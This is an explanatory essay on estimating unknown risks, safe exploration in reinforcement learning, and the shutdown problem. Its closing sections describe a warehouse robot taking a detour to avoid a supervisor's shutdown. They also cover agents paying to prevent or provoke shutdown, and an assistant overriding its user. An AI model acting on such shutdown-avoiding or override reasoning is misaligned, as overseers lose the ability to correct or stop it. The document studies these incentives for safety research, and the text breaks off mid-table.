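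The overlap also gives an estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They tag and release some animals, then count how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. For hazards, let N₁ and N₂ be the lengths of the two lists, N₁₂ the number of hazards on both, and N the unknown total. If the second group is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first group found it, N₁₂ / N₁ should be close to N₂ / N, so N is approximately N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂. Using a slightly adjusted formula, Potts and colleagues estimated that the service had 190 risks. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be missing from both.

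Caseley and colleagues applied the same method to two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military land vehicle. The contractors' final lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, so the estimated total was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. Together they had found 46. In an earlier comparison, which left out some optional features that the ministry later abandoned, the lists had 45 and 33 hazards, with only 22 in common. The estimated total was then 67.5, of which the contractors had found 56. A different auditor made each comparison, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect how the auditors matched the hazards.

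The formula underestimates the total if some hazards are easier to find than others. If a plant has 40 obvious hazards that every team finds and 60 obscure ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding, two teams will each list about 46 hazards, with an average of about 40.6 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 52 instead of 100. Two teams with similar training may agree closely because they miss the same hazards.

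The warfarin service shows how this can happen. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The shared diagram covered only steps under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned needle injuries. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. Hazards that neither group could list cannot appear in the overlap, so the estimate of 190 does not allow for them.

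### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

We could count the missing hazards correctly and still not know how often they will occur. Eighty missing hazards could cause half of all future failures or hardly any. During their wartime codebreaking work, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the combined probability of everything not yet seen. Good published it in 1953.

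Suppose the robot's owner has sorted a log of 200 failed trips by kind of failure, and 14 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 14/200, or 7%. If the owner removed one failure from the log at random, there would be a 7% chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. If the next failure arises in the same way as the earlier ones, its chance of being new should be about the same.

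The same argument works in symbols. Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of kind i. The probability that kind i is absent from n failures is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen kinds is

U = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

In n + 1 failures, kind i appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because its one appearance could be in any of n + 1 positions. Adding these probabilities over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, (n + 1)U, so U is that expected number divided by n + 1. The owner has seen only n failures, so the estimate uses N₁, the number of kinds seen once in those failures, and divides by n instead, giving N₁ / n. The owner can calculate this without knowing the probabilities or how many kinds there are.

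This can also be used to estimate the probability of the catch-all. If one trip in 100 fails, a trip has about a 0.07% chance of failing in a new way. That is well below the 1.8% chance at which an unlisted loss of 100 would justify taking the long route.

The estimate assumes that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same, so a log from before the solvent arrived could mislead the owner. It also requires a record of every failure, and it depends on how the owner sorts failures into kinds. Sorting by exact place and minute might make all 200 unique, which would give an estimate of 100%, while calling them all "delivery problems" would give zero. The estimate also varies by chance. If the log had happened to contain 20 one-off kinds instead of 14, the estimate would have been 10%.

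The formula doesn't include severity. With the same estimate of 7%, new kinds of failure add 0.7 to the expected loss per failure if each causes a loss of 10, and 700 if each causes a loss of 10,000. The log is little help in judging which figure is closer to the truth, because the worst kinds of failure may be too rare to have appeared in it.

The statistician Sandy Zabell discussed the philosophical side of this problem in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992). Theories of induction from Pierre-Simon Laplace to Rudolf Carnap had started with a fixed list of possible kinds, so they couldn't account for a kind that wasn't on the list. Zabell started instead with which observations are of the same kind and which are of different kinds. A robot that has never heard of a solvent spill can't give one a probability, but it can estimate how likely its third failure is to be of the same kind as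 its first, whatever that kind turns out to be.

Suppose the order of the failures carries no information, and every way of dividing them into kinds is possible. Suppose also that the chance that the next failure is of a familiar kind depends only on how often that kind has occurred and on the total number of failures, and that the chance of a new kind depends only on the total. Then after n failures, a kind that has occurred nᵢ times must have probability nᵢ / (n + θ) of occurring next, and a new kind must have probability θ / (n + θ), where θ is higher if the agent expects more novelty. With a θ of 15, the agent would expect about 14 kinds to occur exactly once in 200 failures, and the chance that the next failure is of a new kind would be 15/215, or about 7%. With a θ of 1, that chance would be about 0.5%.

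Zabell's approach shows that an agent can reason consistently about kinds it has never conceived of. The agent still has to choose θ or estimate it from experience, and it can't use the rule to predict what the new kind will be.

### Allowing for unknown risks

The designers of a new spacecraft have no long record of failures, so they calculate the risk of losing the crew from a list of accident scenarios. NASA sets limits for that risk. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) caution against taking such an estimate at face value when deciding whether a system is safe. A chart in the *NASA System Safety Handbook*, by Dezfuli, Benjamin and colleagues, shows that early in the Space Shuttle programme, such analyses had identified only a small fraction of the risk that eventually came to light.

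NASA analysts have proposed a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, based on decades of records from spacecraft, nuclear reactors and aircraft. As an illustration, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, and experience with similar vehicles suggests that the true risk is about four times the calculated one. The designers would then have to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 400.

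Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper's account of NASA's own look back at the Shuttle.

| Estimate | Chance of a catastrophic accident on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers when flights began | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers when flights began | About 1 in 100 |
| Later analysis, first 9 flights | 1 in 9 |
| Later analysis, next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |

The last of those 25 flights was *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986. If the later figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster, so either NASA was very lucky or the figures are somewhat high. The managers' figure is much harder to reconcile with the loss, since it implies a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of any disaster in 25 flights. The later estimate for the first flights is about 11 times the engineers' figure.

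A margin that covered only unknown risks would not have been enough, because NASA knew of the problems that destroyed two Shuttles but underestimated them. Engineers had seen damaged booster seals before *Challenger*, and foam had struck Shuttles before it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. A margin can allow for such underestimates in the total risk, but designers can't tell from it which part to fix. Its accuracy also depends on choosing past systems that resemble the new one.

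Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera and the software misses a pedestrian. It divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers should make the risk from both hazardous areas acceptably low. They can address known hazards by improving the sensors or restricting where the vehicle may drive, then testing the result. They have to search for unknown hazards, for example with long road trials and varied simulations. If a trial reveals the problem with low sun, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix then moves it to area 1.

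Nobody can measure area 3 directly, but a long trial can put an upper bound on how often its hazards occur. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate. If the rate were 3 per n kilometres, a trial of n kilometres would have about a 5% chance of passing without one. After 3 million kilometres with no hazardous event, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial, and only if someone would have recognised a hazardous event when it happened.

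### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model with thousands of queries before users send it many millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate what might happen at the larger scale. The developer specifies an undesirable behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it that way. Since a model's answers to the same query can vary, a query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one.

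Many queries have elicitation probabilities between zero and 1%. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger batch is likely to include more extreme ones. The method therefore uses the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. For n = 100 this is the 99th percentile, and for n = 10,000 the 99.99th.

To extrapolate, the developer takes the negative logarithm of these probabilities and fits a curve to the most extreme ones in the test. In this fit, each tenfold increase in queries divides the negative logarithm by the same factor, which is two in the made-up example below.

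| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would probably see nothing wrong. But the top two rows would already suggest that a million queries would include one that produced the behaviour about a third of the time. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

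The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the test queries resembling those users will send. It could fail if users learned which prompts worked and shared them. Developers can also use the method only to learn that a behaviour they have already specified is more likely than their tests indicated, not to find behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

A longer list only partly helps with this. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier AI safety tests for concentrating on known hazards, and test 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk. Such results can reveal weaknesses that shorter tests miss, but they don't show how many other kinds of risk there are. Teams could get a rough idea of that number by drawing up lists independently and comparing them, as Caseley and colleagues did with the two contractors, but the estimate would still leave out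 hazards that no team could conceive of.

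## Hazards that cannot be learned by trial

A trial may still reveal a hazard that is missing from every list, as the start-up of the Danish distillation unit did with the foaming residue. The operators could then change their procedure and carry on. If the foam had destroyed the unit, they would have learned of the hazard too late to protect it.

An agent that learns entirely by trial faces this problem with every new action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent repeatedly observes its state (its current situation, such as the robot's position and battery charge), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent doesn't know beforehand what its actions will lead to, so it has to find a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by acting and seeing what happens.

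Researchers usually judge such an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a stated reference policy, often the best possible one. Suppose the robot has two chargers, one worth 0.9 per use and the other 0.5, and doesn't know which is which. If it tries each once and then keeps to the better one, its total regret is 0.4, however many times it charges. If the rewards vary by chance, it needs more tries and its regret keeps growing. But with a good learning algorithm, total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. Regret that grows this slowly is called sublinear, and achieving it is the usual standard for having learned an environment.

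### Heaven or Hell

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret if one untested action may do permanent damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

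| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 per step forever | 0 per step forever |
| World 2 | 0 per step forever | 1 per step forever |

Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability p and then has 1,000 steps left. Its expected regret is 1,000(1 − p) in World 1 and 1,000p in World 2. These add up to 1,000, so its expected regret is at least 500 in one of the worlds. In general, it is at least half the number of steps left in one of the worlds, whatever p is, so it grows in proportion to time. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it opens a door.

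Refusing to choose doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent could stay outside for a reward of 0.5 per step, it would avoid the bad door but lose 500 over 1,000 steps in both worlds.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rule traps out. Some researchers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others return the agent to its starting state after each episode, a fixed number of steps. A third approach compares the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell would count as successful by this measure, since no action could improve its situation. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret by this measure in sufficiently general environments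 eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why a learner that must become optimal tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that asymptotic optimality can be dangerous even though it is a forgiving standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its situation at that point. The standard is forgiving because an agent can still meet it after falling into a trap.

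Suppose the robot has pressed a red button five times without any benefit and never presses it again. Imagine a second environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which a sixth press would bring the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the robot has to become optimal in it. But the robot sees the same things in both environments, so it would never press the button in the second one either, and would never become optimal there. It must therefore press a sixth time. The same argument requires a seventh press, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues prove that in any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent must try every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often.

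If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. Its chance of surviving forever is zero, unless it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this opportunity "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act, since even a pen gives a person that capacity. The theorem also applies to events other than destruction. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing it.

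The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand and that nobody resets it. It also assumes that the true environment doesn't let the agent approach the maximum reward forever, because an agent already doing that well would have nothing to gain from exploring further. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption and add that the three most interesting agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments would try everything even without it. Under a weaker version of the theorem, which covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

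The theorem gives no timescale, so the destruction it predicts could be very far off. A designer can also avoid that destruction by giving up the guarantee. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never be sure what he was missing.

An agent that maximises expected reward may also decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives any reward, which the agent initially thinks is 50% likely, or starts to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent values each step at 90% of the one before. At the beginning, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that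 the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps to the safe action.

This kind of agent stops exploring once it expects too little from another try, but its first try may already have been disastrous. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or policy that it can ask to choose an action. The agent asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero.

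### A pessimistic agent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also assumes the worst. It has a set of world-models that predict the results of its actions, and it updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

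Suppose the robot has never driven through the new solvent, and values its options on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Drive through the solvent | Take the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent is harmless | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Solvent slows the robot | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Solvent dissolves its tyres | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

Driving through the solvent has an expected value of 0.79, so a robot that maximised expected value would do it. With β at 85%, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two models and also drives through, because the worst case is 0.8. With β at 95%, it considers all three models and the worst case is 0, so the robot takes the usual route.

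Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

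The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot knocking over the solvent tank. For the true world-model, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until the tank falls and then predicts zero reward forever. While the tank is standing, every observation fits both models equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If β is close enough to 1, the robot therefore always includes the second model among those it considers. The worst case of knocking over the tank is then zero reward, so the robot does something else or, if every option has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

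Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and let c be the twin's initial probability divided by w. The chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (cw).

If w is 10% and c is 1%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while beforehand could help, because the agent would learn more about the true world. If this raised w to 90%, a β of 99.991% would be enough.

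The theorem covers an event only if one of the agent's own models can compute whether the event has happened. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it. A robot whose models contain only walls and shelves has no twin in which the tank falls, so the theorem doesn't cover that event. The guarantee also applies to only one event at a time. The probabilities of all the models add up to 1, so among infinitely many possible events, most must have twins with very small probabilities, and no β below 1 gives a useful guarantee for all of them.

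The mentor can still cause the event. If the mentor knocks over the tank and the rewards continue, the robot learns that the twin was wrong and loses this protection against knocking over the tank itself. Cohen and Hutter still see an advantage in having a mentor choose actions rather than watch the agent and intervene. A person may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions because it would never occur to them, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

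A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably takes only actions that the mentor might also have taken. It doesn't have to imitate the mentor, though. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to prefer the better one. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and they admit that the agent's choices are computable only with very simple collections of models.

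### Learning what the mentor considers safe

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. The mentor never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action.

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
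2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state according to every hypothesis that it hasn't discarded.
3. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.
4. It updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

The check in step 2 keeps the agent safe as long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, because the check then includes that hypothesis, and the mentor takes only safe actions under it.

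In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has one hypothesis for each world. The mentor would never open the right door in World 1 or the left door in World 2. Neither door passes the check, so the agent asks the mentor. If the mentor opens the left door, the agent knows it is in World 1 and has reached Heaven with one question.

The limit on the agent's regret, the reward it loses, grows with the 3/4 power of its planning horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps it cares about. The limit on the number of questions it asks grows with the 1/4 power. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret is 1,000 times as high and the limit on questions is 10 times as high. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In an environment without traps, even someone who acted at random would qualify as a mentor, because random choices are sometimes the best ones.

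Kosoy proved this only for a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. The designer must also set the interval length and the threshold for discarding hypotheses to suit the planning horizon.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot with cameras may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't learn what the mentor would do in each state separately. Plaut and colleagues therefore let their agent rely on similarity between states. They assume that copying an action the mentor took in one state raises the chance of catastrophe in another by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. Suppose the mentor drove at full speed over a film of solvent 0.2 mm deep. If L is 1 percentage point per millimetre, doing the same on a film 0.3 mm deep adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

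At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, then searches its stored examples for the nearest state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is too far away or doesn't exist, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores it as a new example. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions. The agent starts the Heaven or Hell problem with no examples, so it asks before opening a door.

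The agent has to keep its total chance of catastrophe small, which is harder than keeping the average chance per step small. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 steps is 63%. The agent therefore counts fewer states as familiar when its task is longer.

If a single number describes the state, the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks roughly as 1 / T^(1/4), where T is the number of steps. A catastrophe can lose at most about T in reward, so the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If n numbers describe the state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both are sublinear for any n, but only barely when n is large. The figures in the table are only illustrative because they ignore constants and logarithms.

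| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to reduce this share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The robot's camera alone produces far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

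The agent also needs to judge perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two as dissimilar, and someone would need to know about the threshold to build that in.

The agent must also know which class of policies the mentor's policy belongs to, and the class must be simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that without some such condition, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

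All three agents avoid traps by drawing on someone else's knowledge, but they differ in what they need to know beforehand.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the environment | A possibly infinite list of models that includes the true one | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one | No list, but a reliable measure of similarity between states |
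| About the mentor | A possibly infinite list of policies that includes the mentor's | How the mentor behaves under each hypothesis | A learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's |
| What the mentor must do | Avoid whatever event the designers want to prevent | Avoid all traps and sometimes take the best action | Nothing in particular, but the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor |
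| Result | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and probably never causes a given unprecedented event | Low regret compared with the best policy | Sublinear regret compared with the mentor |

None of them protects the robot from a hazard that the mentor doesn't know about either, unless the mentor happens to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues would like future agents to manage without a mentor by learning from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards.

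### Arriving in an unknown state

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reaches states it didn't know existed and has nobody to ask about them. The example is a spacecraft that explores part of its home planet and then leaves it. The agent estimates the value of each action in every state it knows, but has no estimates for a state it has never considered. Zhu and colleagues have the agent fill in these missing values with the average over the states it already knows, whereas reverse Bayesianism leaves the probability of a new possibility open.

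Suppose the robot knows three bays and arrives in a fourth that it has never considered.

| | Value of driving on | Value of turning back |
|---|---|---|
| Bay A | 9 | 5 |
| Bay B | 7 | 4 |
| Bay C | 8 | 3 |
| Average, used for the unknown bay | 8 | 4 |

The robot drives on. This may be the worst thing it can do if the unknown bay is covered in oil, but the dry bays contain no information about oil. After the episode, the robot adds the new bay to its known states, starts from the average values, and corrects them as it gains experience.

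The learning algorithm is optimistic, meaning that by design it overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, so that it tries them and learns their true value. This works only if its estimates are at least as high as the true values. If driving on in the new bay were really worth 9, an estimate of 8 might lead the robot to neglect it. Zhu and colleagues exclude this with the homeland condition, which requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average of the known ones.

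The condition limits how good an unknown state can be, but not how bad, so a bay full of oil satisfies it. The agent would then overestimate the bay's value and discover its mistake only by going there.

The agent can recover from such mistakes because it returns to its starting state after every episode. If the robot skids, it loses at most the rest of that episode's reward and begins the next episode undamaged. Zhu and colleagues also assume that every action has at least some minimum probability of leading from any state to any other. Like the resets, this assumption rules out traps, which are states the agent can never leave. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps each, and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the minimum probability is about 0.4%. Even a wrecked robot would therefore have at least that chance, at every step, of moving to any given working state.

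Under these assumptions, the agent probably discovers every state within about √T episodes, where T is now the total number of episodes. Its regret is sublinear, and the bound on it has only one more term than the bound for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted. The result suits a simulated spacecraft that can start again, but a real one that burned up on its first visit to an unknown planet would have no second episode.

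### The agent's own destruction

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, may be unable even to represent an event of this kind. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates these weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what an agent could do with unlimited computing power.

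In this theory, the agent and its environment are separate systems that exchange messages forever. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The hardware that runs the agent is not part of the environment. AIXI can therefore predict that a falling crate will be followed by a blank camera image and no reward, but in that prediction it is still there to receive the image and choose its next action. Its models also can't contain a complete copy of AIXI, because a computer can run any of the models but can't run AIXI.

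*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a way to represent death for AIXI. Some of the programs that AIXI considers may never produce another output, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives a dry floor 70% and a wet floor 25%, for example, 5% is missing. Martin and colleagues propose treating this missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, after which it would make no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises its total reward would behave the same way if death were a state with a reward of zero forever.

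The choice of reward scale then affects safety. Suppose the robot can keep working for a reward of 0.4 per step or do something certain to destroy it. Working is better, because death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.6 per step but death is still worth 0, so the robot destroys itself. Subtracting 1 would make no difference in a task that never ended, because every option would lose the same amount. According to a theorem in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that knows its true environment will seek death if its rewards range from −1 to 0.

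The proposal gives AIXI something that works like a belief about death, but the missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. That probability need not depend on the crate above the robot or the condition of its processor, so AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying may have little to do with the real dangers.

Experience can correct AIXI's estimate of its risk of death only downwards. Each new observation counts against models in which the agent would probably have died by then, so the longer AIXI survives, the safer its usual behaviour will seem. This needn't change its estimates for actions it hasn't taken, and Martin and colleagues give an example in which it still expects that departing from its usual course would probably kill it. That estimate keeps AIXI out of a trap if it is right, but if it is wrong, AIXI may never find out, because it would have to risk death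 to test it.

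## When an agent and its designers foresee different things

An agent that can foresee its own shutdown may have a reason to prevent it. Designers count an off switch as a safeguard, but if an agent earns reward by finishing tasks, being shut down stops it from earning more.

Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward of 10 for each load it delivers. One load in five is badly stacked and would fall on someone, causing the owner a loss of 100 but not changing the robot's reward. A supervisor on the usual route switches the robot off whenever the load looks unsafe. The robot can avoid the supervisor by taking a detour, which lowers the value of a delivery to 9 for both the robot and the owner.

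| | Reward the robot expects if it hasn't thought of shutdown | Reward it expects if it has | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | −12.8 |

A robot that has never thought of shutdown takes the usual route, as the owner wants. Once it knows that the supervisor stops one trip in five, it takes the detour, and it would do the same for any chance of shutdown above 10%. Learning about the supervisor helps only the robot, whereas learning about spills also helped the owner because a spill was bad for both.

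Some systems are easy to switch off because they don't know that anyone could do it. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero probably doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it has no way to stop them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes proposals to preserve this ignorance by building agents that act as if shutdown will never happen. Some common learning algorithms already do this because they assume the agent will always be free to take the best action later.

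Another proposal is to compensate the agent. If the owner gives the robot a reward of 10 whenever the supervisor stops it, the usual route is worth 10 and the robot has no reason to take the detour. But if the detour turned out to be a shortcut worth 11, the robot would take it unless the owner raised the compensation above 15. At 16, the usual route would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2. But the robot would then get more reward from a shutdown than from a delivery, and might start stacking its loads badly so that the supervisor stops it.

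Thornley's paper *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Suppose the robot faces a single 20% chance of permanent shutdown. It will give up at most 2 to avoid the supervisor if it cares only about its next load, but as much as 2,000 if it cares equally about the next 1,000 loads. Thornley's proposal, described earlier, relies on lasting gaps in the agent's preferences.

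*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes using several rewards in a fixed order of priority. It argues that no single reward can make an agent meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where the agent could switch itself off or tamper with its reward. A robot built this way would first compare routes by whether the supervisor could stop it, and would consider deliveries only to break a tie, so it would never avoid the supervisor to take a shortcut. But its designers would still have to specify what counts as avoiding supervision, and they can specify only the ways they have thought of.

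### The off-switch game

An agent may also accept shutdown because it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it act or switches it off. The action has utility U for the human, and shutdown has utility zero. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know U.

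Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant believes the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an average utility of 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and the average utility in those cases is 30. If she refuses, the utility is zero. Asking therefore has an average utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the assistant does better by letting her decide.

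In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision has the same kind of value as the robot's inspection of the floor, because it tells the robot which case it is in.

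This works only if the robot treats being switched off as evidence about whether its action is good. If lightning sometimes switched the robot off regardless of whether its action was good, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

The incentive to wait can be weak. If the assistant thinks the booking's utility lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better to book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. It would still listen to her if it could then decide for itself, but at an ε of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said.

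Ignoring a human can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But Neth points out that whether an assistant ignores a human depends on its initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down people's preferences correctly. If human signals may be misleading, designers have to get the assistant's beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard.

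In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that learns a person's tastes from imperfect choices, such as between risotto recipes. They find that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. But designers shouldn't make a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports is less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

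### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that would delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

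| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

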